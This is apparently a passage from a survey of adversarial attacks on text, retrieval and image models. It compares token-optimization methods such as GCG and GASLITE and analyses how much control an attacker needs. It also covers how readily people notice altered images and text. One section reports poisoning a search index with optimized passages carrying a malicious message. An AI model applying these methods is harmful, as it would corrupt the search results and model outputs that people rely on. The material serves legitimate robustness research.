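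Most of these attacks are greedy in some way, since they make the best change available now and then look for the next. Lei and colleagues worked out conditions under which this can't go badly wrong. Let S be the set of words that the attacker changes, and let f(S) be the highest score achievable by choosing substitutes for those words. Two properties matter:

- **Monotone:** allowing the attacker to change another word never lowers f. This always holds, because the attacker can leave the extra word as it is.
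- **Submodular:** changing a given word helps less, or at least no more, when the attacker has already changed others. In symbols, if X is contained in Y and the word i is in neither, then f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y).

Suppose the attacker may change m words and the current text falls short of the best possible result by some gap. Adding all m words of the best solution to the current set would close the gap. Under submodularity, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least as much as the gain from adding them together, so at least one word closes 1/m of the gap by itself. Greedy search picks the most helpful word, so it does at least as well. After m rounds, the remaining share of the gap is at most

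(1 − 1/m)ᵐ ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The guarantee is stronger when there are few edits. With three edits, greedy search misses at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the best possible gain, so if the best three edits would raise the score by 0.30, greedy search raises it by at least 0.21.

Without submodularity, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose two edits add nothing separately but 0.30 together, as changes to the two words of a phrase might, while a third edit adds 0.05. A greedy attacker limited to two edits chooses the 0.05 edit first. With one edit left, neither edit in the pair helps, so the search ends with a sixth of the best possible gain. Tracking several candidate sequences of edits at once, as HotFlip does, reduces this risk.

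Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two very simple kinds of text classifier. One is a convolutional network, which processes short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the output layer's weights can't be negative, and the attacker may use only substitutes that don't lower any filter's response. The other is a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and carries only a single number from each word to the next. Two of its weights must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease and must flatten as its input grows.

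The theorem doesn't cover a recurrent network used in the paper's experiments, because that network carried forward 512 numbers, and it doesn't cover the transformers behind modern retrievers. The definition of f also assumes that the attacker finds the best substitutes for all the chosen words together, whereas a typical attack chooses substitutes one at a time and never revisits them. The theorem gives a reason why greedy search might work, but no guarantee for an attack on a real search system.

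### How fluency and meaning shrink the search

All of these methods can produce nonsense unless the attacker restricts the edits. Lei and colleagues allowed at most 15 substitutes per word, chosen for similar meaning, and on most of their data rejected any that made the text much less probable according to a language model. A 20-word text with 15 substitutes per word has 300 possible single replacements and 42,750 possible pairs of replacements. An attacker could test them all, but even the best may not achieve the attacker's goal.

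Ebrahimi and colleagues changed characters in news stories and fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when they counted only mistakes that it made with high confidence. Their attack on a word-level classifier of film reviews succeeded far less often. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original and have a similar token vector, and they did not replace very common words. With one or two replacements per review, they found only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly.

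Both the model and the limit on edits had changed, so the rules about meaning don't explain the whole drop. TextGrad shows that a tighter limit by itself lowers an attack's success rate. Hou and colleagues fooled a BERT sentiment classifier 93.5% of the time when they could alter 25% of the words, and 31.6% of the time when they could alter 5%.

Attackers have more edits to choose from when they can rewrite whole sentences as well as replace single words. Lei and colleagues succeeded on only about 5% of reviews when they could replace 10% of the words, but on almost 60% when they first paraphrased up to 60% of the sentences. A paraphrase can change many words at once and keep the meaning, which a series of single replacements rarely does.

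Instead of fixed rules, Guo and colleagues added two penalties to the loss, one for improbable text and one for text whose meaning had drifted from the original. Without the penalty for improbable text, their attack on a story about Turkey's talks with the European Commission produced "Thecom Commission". With it, the sentence read more smoothly, but "Barcelona" had replaced Turkey, so the story was no longer true.

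Another of their examples began with a statement that there was "no assigned value" for pesticide in water, which contradicted an accompanying text about official limits. The attack replaced "no" with "varying", and the classifier stopped reporting a contradiction. That looks reasonable, since the sentence now means something else. Some attacks that succeed under these penalties therefore change the meaning in ways the similarity measure doesn't detect.

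### A common test of 14 methods

Researchers have usually tested each new method on different models and with different amounts of computing, which makes the results hard to compare. TROPT is an open-source framework that runs many of them under the same conditions. Ben-Tov and Sharif used it to compare 14:

| Approach | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradient estimates of token swaps | HotFlip, AutoPrompt, ARCA, GCG, MAC, GASLITE, PAL |
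| Continuous relaxation | GBDA, PEZ |
| Random or other gradient-free changes to tokens | RAL, QCG, Random Search |
| Building a text token by token with a language model | BEAST, AdvDecoding |

The first test ran the methods on four chatbots, with a compute limit of roughly one GCG run. PAL and MAC, two refinements of GCG, performed best. HotFlip came last, as might be expected of a method that never tests its choices on the real model, and the relaxation methods were also near the bottom. RAL, a version of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient, did about as well as GCG. The gradient is evidently less important for text than for images, provided the attacker can test enough candidates.

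Ben-Tov and Sharif then repeated the comparison on four embedding models used for text search. Each method appended 30 tokens to a passage to bring its embedding closer to the average embedding of queries on a topic. The ranking was much the same. PAL, MAC and GCG did best, with no statistically significant difference among them. Methods that brought passages closer to that average also got them into the top ten results more often.

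The relaxation methods' poor results don't necessarily contradict TextGrad's success. TextGrad wasn't among the 14 methods tested, and it made limited edits to existing sentences instead of writing 20 or 30 tokens from scratch. Ben-Tov and Sharif also didn't tune each method's settings for each model, so some might do better if tuned.

Their retrieval test was closer to a real attack. They planted ten passages in a collection of about 8 million to reach people who searched for Harry Potter. Each passage contained a malicious message followed by optimized text. They used 61 queries to build the passages and another 62 to test them. The attack succeeded on a test query if any of the ten passages appeared in the top ten results.

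The attack on E5, an open embedding model, used gradients and the GASLITE method. OpenAI's proprietary text-embedding-3-small returns embeddings but no gradients, so the attack on it used random search. The attacks succeeded on 72% to 76% of the test queries, a difference of only two or three queries between the models. This was a small demonstration on a single topic, but it shows that an attacker can get text into the top results of a proprietary model without seeing its weights.

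GCG can also find text to match an image. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran it on a version of CLIP to find a caption whose embedding was as close as possible to a chosen image's. With five tokens it found "tiny cup floating cat dragon", which had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the image. With 20 tokens the similarity rose to 0.63, but the caption now included "hellmert" and "edelkitty".

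## Is the obstacle discreteness, or how much the attacker controls?

In the caption search, using 20 tokens instead of five brought the caption closer to the image with the same search method. Text attacks may therefore be weak partly because the attacker controls so little.

The usual explanation is that text is discrete, so an attacker can't follow a gradient from one word to the next. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) names optimizing over discrete tokens as a central difficulty in attacking text, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that images are far easier to attack because pixel values are nearly continuous. If they are right, damaging texts exist and a better search would find them. If the obstacle is instead how much the attacker controls, there may be no damaging text within the attacker's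 limits, and only letting the attacker change more would help.

### Counting the choices

An attacker with b bits of control can choose among 2ᵇ options. If a colour value between 0 and 255 can move by up to 2 steps in either direction, it has five possible levels, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. An image with 150,528 colour values then gives the attacker about 350,000 bits, ignoring clipping at 0 and 255.

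| What the attacker may change | Bits |
|---|---|
| One word in a 12-word caption, with ten candidates for each word | 7 |
| Five free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 78 |
| 20 free tokens from the same vocabulary | 312 |
| All 75 tokens that an attacker can choose in a full-length CLIP text (the others mark its start and end) | 1,169 |
| Every colour value, by up to 2/255 | 350,000 |
| Every colour value, by up to 8/255 | 615,000 |

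An attacker who can freely choose five tokens has about as many options as one who can change 34 colour values, or 11 pixels, by at most 2/255 per value. Even an attacker who can rewrite a whole CLIP text controls about 300 times fewer bits than one who can change every colour value in an image by that amount.

Discreteness can't be what protects the caption in the first row, because the attacker can test all 120 possible edits without a gradient. Five free tokens allow about 3 × 10²³ combinations, far too many to test, so a damaging one could exist without the attacker ever finding it.

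Counting bits ignores how much effect each option has. Replacing "dog" with "shoe" may move a caption's embedding further than adding random noise to every pixel moves an image's. Most of the image's 350,000 bits describe patterns that are about as useless to an attacker as random noise. The count is more informative if an experiment can relate bits of control to results.

### A scaling law for control

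Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, ran such an experiment on language models, making the attacker's input continuous and then varying how much of it the attacker controlled.

Fort gave a model a context of random tokens and chose a random string of t tokens as the target. The attacker could add any numbers to the embedding vectors of the first a tokens. An optimizer adjusted those numbers for up to 300 gradient steps. The attack succeeded if the model's top prediction matched the target at every position.

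For each value of a, Fort estimated t_max, the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%. It grew in proportion to a:

t_max = κa

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one attacked vector controls. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 120.

Two variations tested the law further. In one, the attacker could change only a random fraction f of the numbers in each vector. In the other, a single perturbation had to work on n contexts at once, each with its own target. The results fitted an extended version of the law:

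t_max = κfa/n

The test with a fraction of the numbers shows that control matters even when discreteness plays no part. The numbers the attacker still controlled were continuous and had gradients, yet halving how many there were roughly halved the length of the target.

To compare models, Fort converted inputs and outputs into bits. A vector of d numbers with p bits each holds dp bits, and a token from a vocabulary of V holds log₂ V bits. The number of input bits that the attacker needs for each output bit is therefore

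χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

In Pythia-70M, each vector consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, so it has (2¹⁶)⁵¹² = 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, but its later calculations use the correct product.) One vector controls about 24 tokens, or 378 bits, so χ is 8,192 / 378 ≈ 22.

| Model | Numbers per vector (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
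| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

Fort then attacked Pythia-70M with real tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn and keeping the best one. Controlling one output token took about 8 attack tokens, compared with 1/24 of a token's vector in the continuous attack, so the continuous attack was about 200 times as strong per token.

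Most of that gap disappears when the attacks are compared per bit. The token attack needed 8.3 input bits for each output bit, and the continuous attack needed 21.7. According to the paper's introduction, the two are within a factor of two of each other, but these figures differ by a factor of 2.6, with the token attack needing fewer bits. If the lack of a gradient path between words were a severe handicap, the token attack should have needed many more input bits per output bit than the continuous attack.

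### How far the law carries

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check on the continuous attack. It wasn't a study of attacks, but it also optimized an input vector until a language model reproduced a chosen text. When the text was random words, one vector could make Pythia-1.4B reproduce 139 tokens, close to Fort's figure, and this number grew almost linearly with the number of vectors.

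The number of input bits needed per output bit varies from model to model. Kuratov and colleagues stored 316 random tokens in one vector of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model whose vectors are the same size as Pythia-1.4B's. That is about 6 input bits per output bit, compared with about 15 for Pythia-1.4B.

The comparison with real tokens has much less evidence behind it, because Fort tested only one very small model. The figure of 21.7 assumes that the model uses all 16 bits of every number, which Fort thinks is unlikely. If it used about six, the two attacks would be equally strong per bit. The figure of 8.3 comes from a greedy search that never revisited a choice, and a better search might need fewer tokens. The close match could be partly a coincidence, but neither correction would bring the gap back to anywhere near 200-fold.

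Choosing targets at random also partly determines the experiment's result in advance. An attacker with *a* free tokens has Vᵃ possible inputs, and each produces one output, so the attacker can reach at most Vᵃ of the Vᵗ possible targets. If *a* is smaller than *t*, most targets are unreachable, however good the search is.

Real goals are often less demanding. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) put up to ten chosen tokens in front of Wikipedia passages and tested models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They could make the model predict the token that actually came next in the passage at least 97% of the time, and a target chosen from the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely at least 85% of the time.

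A search attacker may need few output bits too. Suppose an index holds a million items and the attacker's candidate texts score like random items from it. About one candidate in a million would rank first for a given query, so the attacker needs roughly a million candidates, or 20 bits. The 120 versions of the caption are far too few, especially as they all resemble the original. Five freely chosen tokens give 78 bits, which is more than enough if the attacker can find the right combination.

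Fort's law is less informative about imperceptible changes to images, because the attacker could change the vectors by any amount. The paper lists limits on the size of the change as a question for later work.

### When the search misses a text that works

Carlini and colleagues showed that text attacks can fail even when the attacker has enough control. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2 produce a rare continuation, then gave two established attacks the same task. The better attack succeeded in about one test in nine, and in about three in ten when given ten times as many tokens.

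A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no damaging text exists. The results also show that the difficulty of search is hard to separate from how much the attacker controls. Extra tokens probably helped by creating more texts that work, and the attacker needed to find only one.

Search has improved a lot since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms for a task with a known solution, using 15 free tokens to force ten random target tokens. The best algorithm left a tenth as much loss as the best tuned earlier method. Both had the same number of free tokens, so the whole improvement came from better search. The task allows only 1.5 free tokens per target token, whereas Fort's greedy search needed eight.

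Carlini and colleagues also attacked chatbots that accept images, and those attacks succeeded every time. They attribute this to pixels being continuous. But an image gives the attacker both gradients and hundreds of thousands of extra bits, so we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference.

Attacks that alter a language model's token vectors directly remove discreteness but leave the number of positions unchanged. As *MixAT* (2025) points out, someone who can only type can't use these attacks, because the altered vectors generally match no token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a single optimized vector that disrupted reasoning models but stopped working when the nearest real tokens replaced it, often because the replacement moved the vector too far for the attack to work.

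Discreteness seems to explain why that attack failed, but the attacker may also have had too little control. An attacker who controls a single position has only as many real options as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and perhaps none of them has the desired effect.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) compared 20 real tokens with 20 unrestricted vectors. The harmless goal was to make small chatbots answer English prompts in German.

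| Model | 20 real tokens | 20 unrestricted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7% | 70.0% |

There were only 30 prompts, so the difference for Gemma is just two answers. The vectors did worse on Qwen, possibly because both attacks aimed to reproduce an internal pattern associated with German, and a closer match doesn't guarantee a German answer. Using more than 20 real tokens helped little. Twenty tokens gave the attacker enough control for a goal this easy, and a GCG-style search was good enough to use that control.

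Some models resist attack even when the attacker controls many more tokens. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested models that score the steps of a chain of reasoning. Adding 100 optimized tokens raised one model's score from 0.237 to 0.954, while adding 50 raised it much less. A second model's score rose only slightly, and a third's fell. The attack used a continuous relaxation, the approach that did poorly in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, so a stronger search might have done better against the second and third models.

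The main obstacle therefore depends on how much the attacker can change. When the attacker can make only one or two small edits, there are few texts to choose from, and often none of them works. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues' attack succeeded far more often when it could change more of the words. When the attacker can write 20 or 30 tokens freely, a working text is much more likely to exist, and the difficulty is finding it.

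### Turning images into tokens

If discreteness itself made a model safe, converting images into tokens should protect it. Some multimodal models do this. An encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a tokenizer replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed list called a codebook.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) attacked three tokenizers of this kind and measured the effects on several tasks, including multimodal retrieval. Choosing a codebook entry is a discrete step, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. The attack avoids this problem by moving the vectors as far as possible from their original positions before the tokenizer chooses an entry. According to *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), the resulting failures carried over to classification, retrieval and captioning.

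The codebook limits what the later parts of the model receive, but the attacker can still adjust every colour value. A text vocabulary is a stronger barrier because it limits what the attacker can enter.

### Words that mislead a model by accident

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) describes a source of vulnerability specific to discrete inputs. Suppose "definitely" happens to appear more often in a training set's positive reviews than in its negative ones, while "certainly" appears equally often in both. The model may learn to treat "definitely" as a sign of praise. An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" to make a review seem more positive to the model without changing its meaning.

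A large vocabulary will contain many such spurious tokens. Suppose that 50,000 words have nothing to do with whether a review is positive, and that each appears about 100 times in a training set with equal amounts of positive and negative text. Each appearance is then like a coin toss. By chance, about 13% of the words, or 6,600, will appear at least 1.25 times as often in the positive reviews as in the negative ones.

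Kuleshov and colleagues derive a general lower bound on the expected number:

V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

Here V is the number of uninformative words, D is the number of words in the training set, and p is the highest frequency of any uninformative word. The threshold γ is the logarithm of the required ratio, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, D is 10 million and p is 1 in 100,000, so the bound is about 640, which is well below 6,600 because the formula uses only a quarter of the variance that an even split produces. The number of spurious tokens falls as the training set grows and rises as the words get rarer.

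These words let an attacker achieve more with a few bits than Fort's exchange rate implies. The argument assumes that the model has learned the accidental patterns. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word, learns them by construction, but a neural network may not. A retriever could learn similar patterns from its training captions, although Kuleshov and colleagues tested only classifiers.

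In one experiment, replacing about 10% of the words in Yelp reviews with words of similar meaning cut a neural network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%. Random replacements left it at 94.5%. Spurious tokens could explain this result, but so could the network's sensitivity to changes in its word vectors.

Kuleshov and colleagues also changed about 10% of the letters in DNA sequences without changing the proteins they encode, and a gene classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. Accidental correlations are a less likely cause here, because DNA has only four letters and 64 three-letter codes, and the classifier had 100,000 training sequences. When they trained the network on slightly altered vectors, its accuracy under attack rose to 33.9%. At least part of its weakness was therefore the kind of sensitivity to small continuous changes that image models have.

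## When do people notice an altered image or an altered text?

People see the photographs and product listings that a search engine returns, so an attacker who alters them has to consider how they look, unlike an attacker who alters DNA. Whether people notice a change depends on its size and on how people see and read.

### How much contrast the eye needs

The eye responds mainly to contrast, which is a difference in brightness relative to the average. For a pattern that alternates between a bright level L₁ and a darker level L₂,

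contrast = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

On a typical screen, brightness is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2. If an attacker moves the pixels of a mid-grey wall up and down by 8 from a value of 128, they alternate between 136 and 120, and the contrast is about 14%. Engineers also measure distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher figure means less distortion. If every value moves by the full budget ε,

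PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/ε)

| Budget | PSNR | Contrast on a mid-grey wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42 dB | 3% |
| 8/255 | 30 dB | 14% |
| 16/255 | 24 dB | 27% |

People see stripes best when there are about three to five light-dark pairs per degree of the visual field. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) Under good conditions, they can detect stripes of that width at a contrast of about 0.5%, far below even the smallest of these budgets. At 20 pairs per degree, they need a contrast of several percent, and beyond 50 or 60 they can't see the stripes at all.

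Whether people notice a change therefore depends partly on the size of the picture on the screen. Seen from 60 cm, a picture that is 15 cm and 256 pixels wide can contain at most about nine pairs of stripes per degree, and the eye sees stripes of that width well. If a search page shows the picture as a thumbnail 4 cm wide, seen from 40 cm, the limit rises to about 22 pairs per degree. The finest parts of a 2/255 pattern could then become invisible, although zooming in would make them visible again.

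Adversarial patterns often look like fine noise, with neighbouring values moving in opposite directions. The eye blurs neighbouring pixels together, so many of these changes cancel out, as random changes do in a weighted sum. Their effects add up in the encoder, because the attacker chose the direction of each change to match the encoder's gradient. The red, green and blue values of a pixel can also move in opposite directions. This changes the pixel's colour more than its brightness, and the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness.

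### Why leaves hide a pattern that the sky reveals

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern, an effect that vision researchers call masking. It is strongest when the two patterns are similar in scale and direction, so small leaves hide fine noise well. A clear sky has almost no pattern, so it hides very little.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a change becomes visible when it exceeds the larger of three levels and a fifth of the local variation in pixel values. If neighbouring values differ by one or two levels in the sky and by 60 in the foliage, the threshold is three levels in the sky and 12 in the foliage. A change of 8 levels out of 255 is then visible in the sky but not in the foliage. The PSNR is 30 dB in both places because it depends only on the change.

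The brightness of the area matters too. Moving pixels up and down by 8 gives a contrast of about 9% around a value of 200, as in a bright sky, and about 42% around a value of 40, as in a shadow. In practice, reflections from the screen reduce the contrast in the shadow. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that their attack seemed to exploit dark regions, where a small change can look larger.

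### When viewers spot the change

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people use the arrow keys to strengthen a change to a photograph until they thought it was just noticeable. Participants could go back to the original at any time. The 42 who passed the attention checks viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. The ten kinds of change included two attacks on an image classifier and several simple ones, such as altering a rectangle.

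If a norm matched human vision, every kind of change to a given photograph would become noticeable at the same value of that norm. The table shows some of the median thresholds, converted into colour levels and PSNR.

| Change | Size when just noticeable | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw: PGD pattern | about 2 levels (root mean square) | 42 dB |
| Macaw: every value moved toward mid-grey | 8 to 9 levels | 30 dB |
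| Panda: FGSM pattern | about 4 levels | 36 dB |
| Panda: 96 scattered pixels | 31 levels | 48 dB |
| Cat: rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 levels | 47 dB |
| Cat: square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 levels | 36 dB |

Participants tolerated about four times as much fading as PGD noise in the macaw image, probably because fading adds no new texture. Position also mattered. Changes to 288 red values in the cat photograph had a median threshold of 62 levels when the pixels were scattered and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. At the same strength, these two changes have the same size under any pixel norm, so no choice of norm can explain the difference.

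The two attack patterns became noticeable at about 2 and 4 levels, well below the common budget of 8/255. A careful viewer who has the original can therefore often detect an 8/255 attack, even if a casual viewer would miss it. These thresholds come from only three photographs, and the participants were looking for a change and could watch it grow.

Sharif and colleagues had earlier asked people to categorize altered thumbnails and found that two alterations of the same size, measured for example by the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, could lead to different answers. Sen and colleagues object that people notice a change well before it alters what they think a picture shows. They also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

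A change can also be less visible than its norm suggests. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a study in which people chose between original and altered images, with a score of 0.5 meaning no preference. A noise-like attack scored 0.497 with a small budget, but 0.332 when its largest change averaged about a third of the full range. The score for an attack that altered colours fell only from 0.476 to 0.437 as its changes grew. People accept large colour changes if the result still looks like an ordinary photograph.

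### Measures that imitate human vision

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) tries to predict visible differences better than a norm does. It runs both images through a neural network trained to classify pictures and compares what happens inside:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a long list of the network's internal activations for image x, scaled so that large layers don't dominate.

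*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports a test of whether people notice altered images. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second image for a second, and said whether the two images were the same or different. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so guessing and carelessness had little effect. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. An attack's average LPIPS distance, which compares two images by their activations in a neural network, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. Even with an untrained network, this kind of distance predicted that share better than the ℓ2 norm did.

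That correlation compares averages for whole groups of images, so LPIPS can still be inaccurate for a particular photograph. Sen and colleagues found that neither distances inside a neural network nor the other measures they tried matched their participants' thresholds. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of altered images and also found that norms don't correlate with human judgement. They tested fifteen other measures as possible replacements.

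A better measure of visibility helps attackers too. Laidlaw and colleagues built an attack that limits the LPIPS distance instead of the change to each pixel. It was the strongest attack they tested at a given level of visibility, and reduced the most resistant classifier to 2.4% accuracy on a dataset with 100 image categories.

LPIPS is also a neural network and, like other networks, small changes to its input can greatly alter its output. *R-LPIPS* (2023) shows that changing each pixel value by at most 5% of the range can produce a large LPIPS distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used imperceptible changes to reverse which of two images such metrics rate as closer to a third, while people's judgements stayed the same. LPIPS is therefore more reliable for comparing attacks that don't target it than for stopping an attacker who knows about it.

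### Being influenced without noticing

People can notice a faint pattern and dismiss it as noise, or miss it and still lean slightly toward the answer the attacker wanted. Two experiments tested whether patterns designed to fool machines influence people.

Elsayed and colleagues asked 38 people to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a fifth of a second of random black-and-white patterns to interrupt visual processing. The attack changed colour values by 32/255, an amount chosen to be noticeable but too small to change what an unhurried person would think the picture showed. The researchers designed the changes using ten neural networks, each with an added layer that blurred the image toward the edges as the eye does.

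Any strong noise can make a picture harder to recognize, so the experiment also used the same pattern upside down, which kept its size but no longer lined up with the picture. Participants were less accurate with the aligned pattern in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and task. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) analysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that the aligned pattern raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

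In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, participants might see an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". With a budget of 40/255, they chose the attacker's target more than half the time, which blurring or noise alone wouldn't explain.

Short exposure made these effects easier to measure, because people rarely make such mistakes when they have time. In a later version with unlimited viewing, 50 participants confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time with the aligned pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the pattern may have covered useful details, which could explain part of the original effect.

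They therefore ran three new experiments, each with almost 400 participants, unlimited viewing time and budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object. In one experiment, they might see two pictures of the same omelette, one altered toward "cat" and the other toward something else, and choose which looked more like a cat. The original picture gives no reason to prefer either version, so even a slight influence from the alterations can show up in the answers.

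Averaged over the perturbation budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the budget. In the omelette-style experiment at 2/255, people chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a neural network that the attacker hadn't used did so on 85.3%. The effect on people is statistically reliable but small, and part of the gap between people and the network may be due to inattentive participants.

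These percentages don't measure how many people noticed the change. The participants always saw two altered versions, and nobody asked them whether either looked altered. In a control experiment, the targeted images looked more distorted than versions with a mirrored pattern, but this didn't explain people's choices. Participants made few mistakes when they classified the altered images one at a time, even at 16/255.

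Other researchers had studied images that were plainly strange, including collages and patterns like television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often predict the label a machine would give such images. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, the agreement between people and machines was weak, depended on the choice of images and answers, and fell close to chance under stricter controls. Neither result bears much on a search attacker, who needs the retriever to respond to the pattern and the viewer to ignore it.

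### Why readers miss typos that they can see

On a screen, changing a single character turns a group of pixels from black to white or the reverse, at nearly full contrast. Ordinary print is also larger than the smallest letters most people can read, so the eye has no difficulty with a changed letter. (Characters that leave no visible trace are an exception.)

Readers miss typos because they don't inspect every letter. Their eyes move along a line in jumps, usually rest on a word for about a quarter of a second, and skip roughly a third of the words, mostly short and predictable ones. In proofreading experiments, people tend to miss more errors in words such as "the" than in longer, less common words. They also tend to miss more errors that preserve a word's overall shape than errors that change it.

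Readers cope especially well with swapped letters, though they can understand a sentence and still notice that something is wrong with it. Most people recognize "jugde" as "judge", since the letters are right and nearly in the right places. But Keith Rayner and colleagues found in 2006 that such swaps slowed reading by about 11% in the middle of words, 26% at the end and 36% at the beginning.

An attacker who relies on typos also has to get past spelling checkers, which check every word. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, excluded character edits from their study because people detect them easily and software can often undo them.

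A synonym avoids both problems. It is spelled correctly, and a reader who never saw the original can judge only whether the word fits. "Liken" fits in place of "compare", but automatic substitutions are often clumsier. Morris and colleagues give two examples that a reader could suspect without seeing the original. In one, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" in a film review to "Gargantuan character interaction". In the other, a "romantic ride" became a "sappy motorbike".

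### How often readers detect altered text

Morris and colleagues mixed original film reviews with versions altered by TextFooler and asked judges which were real. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers required substitute words to be much closer in meaning and rejected edits that a grammar checker flagged, accuracy fell to 58.8%.

The stricter rules also blocked most attacks, cutting TextFooler's success rate against a BERT classifier of these reviews from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing only the rule about similarity between individual words raised it to 52.9%. This kind of attack is therefore hard to hide from readers, because most edits that fool the model also look odd or change the meaning.

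The Morris study had only ten participants and tested few attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people and tested nine word-replacement attacks on reviews of up to 50 words. In the first part of the study, each participant saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time in random order. They labeled each review as positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

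| Result | Altered texts | Original texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants suspected a computer had altered it | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Participants gave the correct label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

The suspicion rates correspond to an accuracy of about 69%, almost the same as in the smaller study. Participants suspected between 46.5% and 68.5% of altered texts, depending on the attack. For two attacks, they labeled only 55.4% of the altered reviews correctly, which is close to chance. Many of those reviews probably no longer expressed the opinion that the attacker was supposed to preserve.

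People missed about half of the altered words in a text even when they were looking for them. Participants who suspected a text had been altered found 45.3% of the changed words, and in a separate test where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4%. Choosing words at random would have done much worse, because the attacks changed at most 40% of the words, and under 20% on average if the sizes of the attacks were spread evenly as planned.

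Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts that they rated least clear but only 25.5% of those they rated very clear, not far above the 21.4% for originals. An attacker who can produce many candidates and keep only the clear ones might therefore do much better than these averages suggest. Unexpectedly, participants suspected only 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw a grammatical error, compared with 73.0% of those in which they saw none, perhaps because they think of mistakes as something people make.

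Attackers can't rely on a language model to pick altered sentences that look natural. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, replaced words in eight-word sentences while keeping each sentence at least as probable according to one of nine language models. They asked 100 native English speakers which version they were more likely to encounter. People tended to choose the original, even when GPT-2, the model that best matched their judgements overall, assigned the altered version at least as high a probability. In one case, "I need to see how this played out" became "You have to realize is that noise again". Another version of the same sentence, "I wait to see how it shakes out", reads much better.

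GPT-2 and the word-swapping attacks in the two suspicion studies are old. A current language model can rewrite a whole passage fluently, and readers would probably suspect fewer of its rewrites. But the rewritten passage would still have to fool the retriever, and changing it to do that might bring back some of the awkward wording.

### Comparing the two fairly

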